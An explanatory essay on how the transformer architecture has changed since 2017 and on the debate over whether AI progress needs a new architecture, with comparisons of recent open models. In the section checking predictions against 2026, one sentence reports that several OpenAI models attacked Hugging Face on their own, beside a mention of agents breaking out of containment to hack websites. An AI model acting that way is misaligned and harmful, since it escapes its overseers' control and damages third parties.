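In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which dropped most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. As Schneider (2024) explains in *What comes after transformers?*, it cuts an image into small squares called patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a position embedding. A standard transformer encoder then processes the resulting tokens. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the 224 × 224 image that AlexNet takes becomes 196 tokens, each starting as a list of 768 numbers.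 Schneider notes that transformers need more training data to make up for having fewer built-in assumptions.

Later designs combined features of convolutional networks and transformers. The Swin Transformer (2021) limits attention to local windows and builds feature maps at several resolutions, as convolutional networks do. ConvNeXt (2022) is a ResNet updated with design choices from transformers.

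The image and language lines joined in 2020, when the vision transformer applied the transformer to image recognition. Its residual connections came from the original 2017 transformer, which had taken them from ResNet, an image network.

### Changes inside the transformer's layers

According to Skarupke, the source code of a recent open language model still looks much like the 2017 design. Both stack attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalization layers, and the differences are in the details of each component.

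The most visible change, dropping either the encoder or the decoder, came early. A translation system needed both, an encoder to read the English and a decoder to write the German. OpenAI's GPT (2018) kept only the decoder, without the step that draws on an encoder, and learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. A question and its answer then form a single sequence, which suits almost any task people can write down. Google's BERT, from the same year, kept only the encoder and learned to fill in missing words, but today's chat models descend from GPT's design.

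GPT-2 (2019) moved layer normalization from the end of each block to the beginning:

2017: output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))
GPT-2: output = x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

The original transformer applies layer normalization after each residual addition, so the first layer's input is rescaled 12 times before it reaches the top of a six-layer encoder. The newer design normalizes the input to each sublayer instead. The first layer's input then reaches the top through additions alone, and deep stacks are easier to train.

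RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich published in 2019, simplifies layer normalization. It divides a token's numbers by their root mean square without first subtracting the mean, which saves a little arithmetic. The list (2, 4, 6) becomes about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39), whereas layer normalization gives about (−1.2, 0, 1.2).

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE (2021), replaced the sine and cosine waves. Instead of adding anything to the embeddings, the network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, then

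(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

so the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A query at position 12 and a key at position 10 get the same score as the same query and key at positions 112 and 110. With RoPE, relative position is built into the formula, so the network does not have to learn it from the waves.

The feed-forward network changed as well. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, proposed SwiGLU as a replacement for ReLU. The network expands a token's list x twice, with two learned matrices W and V, and multiplies the results number by number:

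Swish(xW) · xV, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SwiGLU applies Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, to one list of numbers and multiplies the result by a second list. The first list can therefore act as a gate that lets some of the numbers in the second through and suppresses others. Google's PaLM used SwiGLU in 2022, and many later models have used it too.

### Less memory and less arithmetic per token

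When a model writes text, it compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. Programs store the old keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For long texts, this cache can exceed the GPU's memory. Grouped-query attention (2023) keeps separate queries for every head but lets several heads share one set of keys and values. If 64 query heads share 8 sets, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and uses learned matrices to turn that list into keys and values for all the heads.

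Mixture of experts saves arithmetic in the feed-forward layers. Schneider notes that the idea dates from before 2000. Shazeer and colleagues applied it to LSTMs a few months before the transformer paper, and Google brought it to large transformers in 2020. Each layer has many feed-forward networks (the experts) instead of one. A small learned router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. The router may send most tokens to a handful of experts, so that the others learn little. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received.

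The savings can be large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its router picks 16 of 896 experts.

### Hybrids that replace most of the attention

Grouped queries and latent lists shrink the cache, but it still grows with the text. Linear attention, which dates from 2020, removes the growth. Suppose that the model skips softmax and uses the raw match between query and key as the weight. The output for a query q is then a sum over all earlier tokens, and it can be rearranged:

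Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The bracketed term on the right is a matrix whose size does not depend on the number of tokens. The program adds each new token to it and can then discard the token's key and value. In K3 this matrix is 128 × 128 for each head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

That makes it a hidden state, much like the LSTM's. But the update here applies no nonlinear function to the old state, so the program can process whole blocks of tokens in parallel during training, which an LSTM does not allow.

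A matrix of fixed size cannot hold everything, however. Suppose it has stored the value (10, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 10) under the key (0, 1). Now a third token arrives with the key (1, 0) again and the value (0, 4). Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so a query of (1, 0) returns (10, 4), which is neither. Newer versions use the delta rule. They first look up what the matrix returns for the key, here (10, 0), and then add only the difference between that and the new value:

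1. The difference is (0, 4) − (10, 0) = (−10, 4).
2. The program adds this difference under the key (1, 0).
3. A query of (1, 0) now returns (0, 4), and a query of (0, 1) still returns (0, 10).

Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting by using one number to shrink the whole matrix at each step. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, uses a separate number for each entry of the key, so the model can keep some features for a long time and drop others quickly. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA forgets in the same way as Gated DeltaNet if all those numbers are equal.

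Engineers have used state-space equations for more than 60 years to describe systems whose next state depends on the present state and an input. Mamba (2023) used them in a language-model layer where each token's content affects what enters the state. In its pure form, Mamba has no attention.

Most developers who adopt such layers keep some attention for exact lookups. Jamba (2024) alternates Mamba and attention layers in a fixed ratio, and *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at eight billion weights in which a hybrid with a small share of attention beat both pure designs. The usual pattern is now three layers that need less computation followed by one with full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists 20 KDA layers and 7 MLA layers for Kimi Linear, from October 2025,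 and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 with full attention for the largest Qwen3.5. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, Hymba, which runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side in the same layer.

K3 took this pattern to a much larger scale, with 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. Earlier in 2026, Skarupke wrote that released models still did not really use linear attention. SGLang, which makes software for running language models, puts K3's cache at 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used MLA. For a text of a million tokens, that is 27 gigabytes instead of 105. The KDA layers add about 54 megabytes per request on each GPU, whatever the length of the text.

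### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beside the 2017 transformer

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a technical report DeepSeek published in September 2026, describes the model of the same name as a transformer with mixture of experts. It has 40 layers and 552 billion weights in its main network. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, and it is among the highest scorers in Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models.

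| Part of the 2017 transformer | In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding for each token | Same | Unchanged |
| Several heads with queries, keys, values and softmax weights | Same | Unchanged |
| Mask that blocks later tokens in the decoder | Same, now in all 40 layers | Unchanged |
| Attention, then feed-forward, in each layer | Same | Unchanged |
| Softmax over the vocabulary to choose each next token | Same | Unchanged |
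| Attention to every permitted position | Attention to recent tokens and a selection of older ones | Modified |
| Separate keys and values in every layer | Partly shared between layers | Modified |
| One feed-forward network per layer | Mixture of experts | Modified |
| One residual connection around each block | Several parallel residual streams | Modified |
| Layer normalization after each block | RMSNorm before each block | Modified |
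| Separate encoder and decoder | Two halves of one stack | Modified |
| Encoder attention to later words | None | Gone |
| Sine and cosine position encoding | RoPE | Gone |
| ReLU | SwiGLU | Gone |

DeepSeek still uses attention, but over far less of the text. It compresses each group of neighboring tokens into a single entry. For each query, a small scoring network called the indexer picks the most relevant entries (512 in the upper half of the model), and attention runs over these and a window of recent tokens. Some layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer, and some reuse its selection too. With these savings and a 4-bit number format, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek's first model used about 390 kilobytes per token, 437 times as much.

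Models that follow GPT's design have only a decoder, but DeepSeek has now added something like an encoder again. The lower 20 layers of V4.1-Flash form a "causal encoder" and the upper 20 a decoder. For the long-range part of their attention, the upper layers take keys and values from the encoder's final output, much as the 2017 model's German decoder took them from its English encoder. In the new model, however, both halves process the same text, and no token in the encoder can draw on later ones. The new split is meant to save computation, cutting the arithmetic of reading a long prompt by nearly half because most of the prompt only has to pass through the lower layers.

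The change to the residual connection is easier to judge from its formula. ResNet computes y = x + F(x). DeepSeek's version, which the company introduced in its previous generation and described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), carries several copies of the token's list, stacked as the rows of X:

new X = BX + C F(AX)

A mixes the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. With a single stream and all three coefficients equal to 1, the formula is the same as ResNet's. An earlier version without limits on B often became unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek therefore requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. If B is (0.7, 0.3; 0.3, 0.7) and two streams hold 10 and 0, they become 7 and 3, so mixing moves the signal between streams without amplifying it.

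V4.1-Flash also has parts with no counterpart in the 2017 transformer. The largest is Engram, a set of lookup tables with 196 billion weights, from which the network retrieves learned lists of numbers for the last two, three and four tokens. Another is the image encoder, a vision transformer descended from the image line. Vision transformers usually keep only one convolution, which cuts the image into patches and embeds them, but DeepSeek replaced it with a plain matrix multiplication.

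Most of the changes in the table reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. According to DeepSeek's report, lengthening a text from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the series retains the transformer architecture. The table largely supports that, although the number of parts it counts as unchanged depends on how finely one divides the design.

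### Are the hybrids a new architecture?

K3 is harder to classify, and the people who work with it use different labels. NVIDIA (2026) lists its architecture type as "Transformer." LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) calls it "a new hybrid architecture" and reports that it breaks most of the assumptions built into the software that runs such models. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), describes KDA and attention residuals as "two architectural updates."

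Attention residuals change the path between layers. In the 2017 design, each block's output is added to a running sum. In K3, a layer can weight the outputs of earlier layers by an attention score, so attention works across layers as well as across the text. K3 also has no position encoding. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, believes it is the first leading model to do without one throughout. K3 gets word order from its KDA layers, which process tokens in sequence.

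K3 counts as a modified transformer only if the frame defines the architecture. That frame is a tall stack of similar layers that alternates between mixing information across tokens and processing each token alone, with connections that carry information past each block. K3 fits it, and by this definition attention is one of several ways to do the mixing, so replacing it is a larger change of the same kind as replacing ReLU. But much of the frame is older than the transformer. Google's recurrent translation system of 2016 already had stacks of eight layers with residual connections, and attention between its encoder and decoder. By the same definition, the transformer would come close to being a modification of that system, except that the earlier system lacked the separate feed-forward step.

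Someone who calls K3 new assumes instead that the operation that moves information between tokens defines an architecture. The argument that the transformer was new rests on the same assumption, since "Attention Is All You Need" mainly removed recurrence. K3 has a recurrent state in about three quarters of its layers.

One objection is that Bahdanau and colleagues combined recurrence with attention in 2014, so the hybrids may look more like a return to an old idea than a new one, although the recurrent layers of 2014 could not train in parallel. Another is that nobody has said what share of the layers has to change for an architecture to count as new. One linear layer in 40 would hardly be enough, though removing attention entirely surely would be. Developers have stopped well short of that. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven hybrids from 2026, including K3, and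 finds that the median model keeps attention in a quarter of its layers.

In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces the other 24 with a sparse form of attention. According to Raschka, an indexer now picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query, whereas K3's MLA layers covered the whole text.

Defining an architecture by how it moves information between tokens seems to fit the history better, because that is usually why people call the transformer a breakthrough. By that standard, K3 is a larger departure than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and arguably a new architecture made from published parts, as the transformer was. If relying on published parts makes K3 less novel, it probably makes the transformer less novel too.

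### The closed models

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs but do not make the strongest models. When Moonshot released K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap could come from data, compute, training methods or architecture, and outsiders cannot tell which.

In 2024 Schneider found that OpenAI had not released GPT-4's technical specifications and that there was no official information on the architecture of Anthropic's Claude. Google had confirmed that Gemini was a transformer and that version 1.5 used mixture of experts, but gave few other details. There has been little sign of more openness since. Even the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is unknown (Willison, 2026). When OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models in November 2026, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as "rare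 transparency" from a closed laboratory. But those figures measure how well the models predict code, not how they are designed.

Outsiders can measure a closed model's speed and price, but these do not identify its architecture either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, uses softmax attention in every layer, yet its costs stay nearly flat as texts get longer, so low costs on very long texts are not proof of linear attention. Public evidence therefore cannot show whether the leading closed models contain a new design, and their developers' silence is not evidence that they do.

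## The view that progress waits on rare new architectures

Most people who think AI needs another transformer agree that today's models are useful and still improving. They argue that every design has a limited range, and that engineers can spend years improving a model inside that range without getting outside it. The argument has three steps:

1. A few changes of architecture made possible what refinement of the older designs could not.
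2. Refining any single design brings smaller and smaller returns.
3. Present models lack certain abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and their design makes these hard to add.

If all three are true, further large advances need a new architecture, and the field should be looking for one.

Three prominent researchers have made versions of this argument since late 2025, and each now has a company pursuing it. Sutskever, of the AlexNet team, runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs. Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning-model team, left in January 2026 and co-founded Core Automation. They disagree about what is missing, and Sutskever emphasizes new ideas in general more than architecture.

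### Limits that a new design removed

Residual connections are probably the best example for the first step, because extra layers had made plain convolutional networks worse, and with shortcuts they made the networks better. The transformer is another good example because it can read a whole sentence in parallel, which no amount of tuning would have let an LSTM do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the training budget. AlexNet fits less well. It was a much larger LeNet with a better activation function, so a good part of its lead may have come from size and data.

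In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, Sutskever added that these advances took little compute to find. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which Sutskever estimates equal about two of today's. If so, a shortage of ideas is holding the field back, and Sutskever thinks there are now more AI companies than ideas.

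Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after other people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Inventing a new architecture may therefore take much less compute than recognizing its value. A small laboratory could have the next transformer among 50 candidates and be unable to tell which it is. Sutskever answered that SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, could spend most of it on research, while its rivals had customers to serve. Patel replied that companies like OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

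Sutskever's list of advances that needed relatively little compute also includes o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Because o1 was a change in the training recipe, it supports searching for new ideas but doesn't show that the next one has to be an architecture.

### Why refinement brings less and less

The second step has some mathematics behind it. As a developer scales up one pretraining recipe, the loss L falls roughly as a power of the training compute C:

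L = L₀ + A / C^α

L₀ is the minimum loss, and A and α are constants that researchers measure. If α is 0.05 and the loss is now 1.0 above the minimum, using 100 times the compute reduces that gap to 0.79, and another factor of 100 reduces it to 0.63. The second step takes 100 times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by only 0.16, compared with 0.21.

Sutskever made the same point when he told Patel that training at 100 times the present scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the supply of text for pretraining is finite in any case.

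However, the formula is of little use for predicting when progress will slow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. If growth continues at that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just over three years. A small drop in loss may also make a model much more capable. And the curve describes only one training method, while developers have already added a second, reinforcement learning.

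Tworek's argument is about that second recipe. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Core Automation's founders, Tworek once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and so predicted in 2024 that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might arrive in 2025. Test scores then rose as expected, but reliability in ordinary use did not keep up.

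Tworek's explanation is that researchers design training tasks around the abilities they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so the scores are almost bound to rise. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody trained the model for. In Tworek's view, the laboratory learns from the resulting failures rather than the model, because its staff collect examples of them and retrain the model.

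Tworek's reasons for leaving OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, suggest why large companies may not look for a better architecture themselves. He says the leading laboratories all refine the same transformer because each has to keep showing a competitive model to hold its users and justify its spending on GPUs. He also says that rigid teams make it hard to work across fields, and that very high pay makes researchers unwilling to risk their jobs on research that is unlikely to succeed. LeCun describes Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging," according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. These are reasons to expect companies to search too little for a better architecture, but they are not evidence that one exists.

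### Learning after training has ended

The argument depends mostly on its third step. The ability that proponents of this view mention most often is continual learning. Training sets a model's weights, which stay essentially fixed after release. 机器之心 reports Tworek's account of the two existing ways around this.

One way to give a trained model new information is to put it in the text the model reads, which is called in-context learning. This works immediately and cannot damage what the model learned in training. But space is limited, and the new information is lost when the session ends or the program shortens the text to make room. Tworek's example is a coding assistant that keeps only the last few dozen minutes of work.

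The other method is fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps adjusting the weights with new data. The changes last, but they may overwrite older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning also takes far more examples than a person would need. Tworek wants a third method, in which the architecture itself contains a rule for turning new experience into lasting changes.

There is some evidence that models lack this ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in a test called EBR-bench, models played a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over and showed little sign of learning from experience. This is only one game, and the result dates from July 2026, before OpenAI released its Astra model, but it tests the claim directly, which most benchmarks do not.

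It is less clear that the transformer causes catastrophic forgetting, which affects neural networks trained by gradient descent in general, including LSTMs. A better training method might solve the problem without changing the architecture. Core Automation's founders partly concede this when they say their new design need not discard the transformer.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever puts more weight on generalization, meaning how well a model handles cases unlike those it trained on. In the interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

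Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from little practice. Sutskever infers that people may have a better learning method, and that a machine could have it too. He cautions that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

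### Predicting the physical world

LeCun says language models lack a world model. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A program with one can try out plans before acting. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

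LeCun argues that the method behind language models does not carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Even a video frame as small as AlexNet's input holds about 150,000 numbers, so there are far too many possible next frames to list, and much of what happens in them is unpredictable. In a film of a car on a tree-lined road, a model can predict the car's path but not how each leaf will flutter. If it has to produce every pixel, it must make up the leaves' movements. LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), converts the video into a more abstract list of numbers and predicts only that list, so the model can learn to omit unpredictable details like the leaves' movements. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun says AMI's V-JEPA models can already flag physically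 impossible events in video.

LeCun also argues that text provides too little information. All the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and LeCun estimates that a child's visual cortex receives as much in four years, or 1.7 million bytes a second over roughly 16,000 waking hours. The comparison overstates the information in vision relative to text, because most of what a child sees is repeated from one moment to the next, and text is much less repetitive.

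LeCun's claim that a child gets as much data as the largest language model also conflicts with what Sutskever believes. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data, and that a five-year-old, who spends most of the time at home, sees very little variety. LeCun's position implies that models need a different kind of data and a different prediction task, while Sutskever's implies that they need to get more from each example. Both could be true, but the two men mean different things when they say something is missing, so their agreement supports the view less than it seems to.

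### Computing for longer before answering

Rohan Anil, Tworek's co-founder and formerly one of the leaders of pretraining for Google's Gemini, names a fourth limit. A transformer has tens of layers, up to about a hundred, so it takes a fixed number of steps from input to output, however hard the problem is. Reasoning models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token brings another pass through all the layers. According to 机器之心, Anil considers this a patch that is slow because the model has to write the tokens one after another.

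A looped transformer addresses the same limit by feeding the output of a block of layers back into that block. A block of 10 layers that runs four times gives 40 layers' worth of steps with the weights of 10. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited its use and promised more detail later. Kahn also mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Every pass takes the same amount of arithmetic, so looping alone does not reduce the total, and the savings presumably come from smaller models or less written reasoning.

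Astra therefore gives some support to both sides. A leading company changed its architecture to get past a limit, which fits the third step, but it did so by modifying a transformer.

### Stopping, slowing and costing more

None of these researchers predicts that language models will stop improving soon. They differ on how far present methods can go.

| | What is missing | Without a new approach | Own forecast |
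|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting the results of actions in the physical world | Models stay useful for language and code but never reach human-level intelligence | At the very best, "on a good path" toward it within five years (April 2026) |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalization and learning on the job | Models keep improving and earn large revenues, but stall short of a human-like learner | Such a learner in 5 to 20 years (November 2025) |
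| Tworek | Learning after release | Models improve mainly at tasks that laboratories define | AGI by about 2029 (January 2026) |

LeCun and Sutskever both think present methods cannot produce human-level intelligence or a human-like learner, but they are not making a prediction about next year's models. Tworek's claim is milder. He expects AGI by 2029, so he can hardly be predicting a long stall, and he means that a new idea has to arrive before then. Anil objects to written reasoning mainly because of its cost.

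### Companies that are trying to replace or extend the transformer

Investors have put a lot of money into this search. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. Globes' Hebrew edition described the aim as overcoming the memory limits of existing models and adapting to each user in real time. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in its first round. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company promises learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers.

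Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica in September 2026 that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. The company has built an alternative, BDH, that reasons in its internal numbers instead of in written text. BDH has 150 million weights, fewer than the larger transformer of 2017. Patel's objection to Sutskever applies here too, since many designs look promising at that size and the transformer's reputation rests on much larger models.

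### Checking a prediction against 2026

Critics of this view reply that larger or better-trained models of the same family have passed supposed limits like these before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics name a milestone, see AI reach it, and name another. He writes that twenty years ago even the most conservative computer scientists would have accepted two signs that it was time to worry: AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Kahn, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026.

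In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out," although models would continue to improve. As an example of their weakness, he described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

A year later, progress showed little sign of petering out. By the middle of 2026, the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently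 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls a dinner companion suggesting the night before that such a proof was still several years off.

These results count against a strong reading of the two-students comparison, because a student who has only memorized known techniques should not be able to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years. They do not refute Sutskever, who gave no date for the slowdown and expected improvement in the meantime. Predictions of faster progress have also failed, including Tworek's prediction that AGI might come in 2025.

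People who hold this view answer that a system may pass a test only because developers trained it for that kind of test. Such training works especially well in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers and developers can generate unlimited practice problems. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might combine Lean and synthetic data in a way that would not work in other fields. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's architecture, training or failure rate.

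That answer is reasonable and fits Epoch AI's results. In the same summer, models rebuilt large programs but showed little sign of learning from a board game they played repeatedly. But the same answer can be used to dismiss any success, so to avoid Aaronson's charge, people who hold the view have to say in advance which result would change their minds. A good candidate would be a transformer improving steadily as it repeatedly plays an unfamiliar game, if its developers had not trained it on such games. That result would remove the best evidence for the third step.

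Secrecy makes this view harder to test. The models behind the Riemann proof are closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they belong to the same architectural family as the models of 2025. If they used a new design, their success would support the view that progress needs one. But that design would also have arrived without the visible break that people associate with AlexNet and the transformer.

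## The view that progress is many small changes, more data and more computing power

People who doubt that further AI progress depends on a new architecture usually argue from the field's history. The best-known version of this argument is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

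Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with networks that learn their own.

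Sutton attributes this to researchers working as if the available compute were fixed. Adding human knowledge to a program helps over the few years of a project, and researchers find it satisfying. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and the added knowledge often makes the program harder to scale up. The program's progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use the extra compute overtakes it.

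Sutton's essay is compatible with the view that architecture matters. He recommends methods that keep improving as compute grows, and the transformer is one, so someone looking for the transformer's successor could agree with the whole essay. The claim that progress does not need a successor needs further evidence, which its supporters have looked for in small improvements, in data and in the efficiency statistics themselves.

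### Small improvements that add up

Skarupke reviewed about two years of changes to language models, up to January 2026, and found few that looked like breakthroughs. Even DeepSeek's algorithm for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models was, in Skarupke's judgment, only a small step beyond one from 2017. Other examples are the number format in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which has 15 distinct values, and a contest to train a language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The winning time fell from 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in two years, and Skarupke credits better optimizers with half of that.

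Small gains compound, so thirty independent improvements of 5% each would multiply efficiency by 4.3. In practice, improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was well under half the product of the individual gains.

A small change can also make a model useful for new tasks. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and Llama 3.1 could read 16 times as many, mostly because engineers had learned how to extend the existing position encoding. Skarupke would still be surprised if there were no big steps as well.

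### Better data

The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress is that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, but the essay notes that the two designs don't look different enough to explain that gain.

Beren Millidge proposed in August 2025 that better training data accounts for part of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress." They usually measure the growth in compute and give that name to the rest of the improvement. Developers now aim much of their training data at the tasks they care about, and they pay for expert work on a large scale. Surge AI, one of the suppliers, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

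Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how much the right data can reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation explains how existing models can be copied with less compute better than it explains progress at the frontier.

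Patel and Han (2026) ran the most direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to data and a 3.7-fold gain to model changes. They warn against concluding that the work on models mattered less. They think much of that work kept training from failing as models, texts and GPU clusters grew, a benefit that hardly shows up in an experiment on small models. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

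Data is also hard to separate from algorithms. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its algorithm generated its training data, so it is odd to credit the data and not the algorithm. The same applies to reasoning models, whose practice problems would have been of little use without reinforcement learning. This weakens the claim that data matters more than algorithms, but it doesn't support the case for new architectures, because a change in reinforcement learning is not a change in architecture.

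### Sorting the efficiency trend by kind

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026, thinks the famous estimates of algorithmic progress mix up different things. Byrnes sorts the improvements into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, optimizers, normalization | The transformer, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
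| Longer texts | Smaller KV caches, cheap ways to extend a trained model's range | Very important, but no number |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | Faster attention code, coarser number formats | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | Important, but no general number |
| Changes that efficiency does not capture | Training on human feedback, reasoning, image input, tools | None |

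The estimate for the core algorithm is about 30% a year. It allows up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes together, and 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Gains from hardware optimizations cannot grow exponentially forever, because a GPU cannot be more than 100% busy and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

Byrnes then uses the categories to discount two much faster estimates. In one, Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months. If the transformer needed a tenth of the LSTM's compute at the scale of 2018 and a hundredth at the scale of 2025, its measured advantage would grow tenfold, or 39% a year, even if the algorithm stayed the same. A commenter objected that Epoch AI has data on models of many sizes from the same years, which should in principle make it possible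 to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms, although the data are noisy.

The other estimate is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a factor of 16,000, and Byrnes doubts that even a factor of 3,000 is right. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, coordination problems cut this to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the only overall change is that it has more chips.

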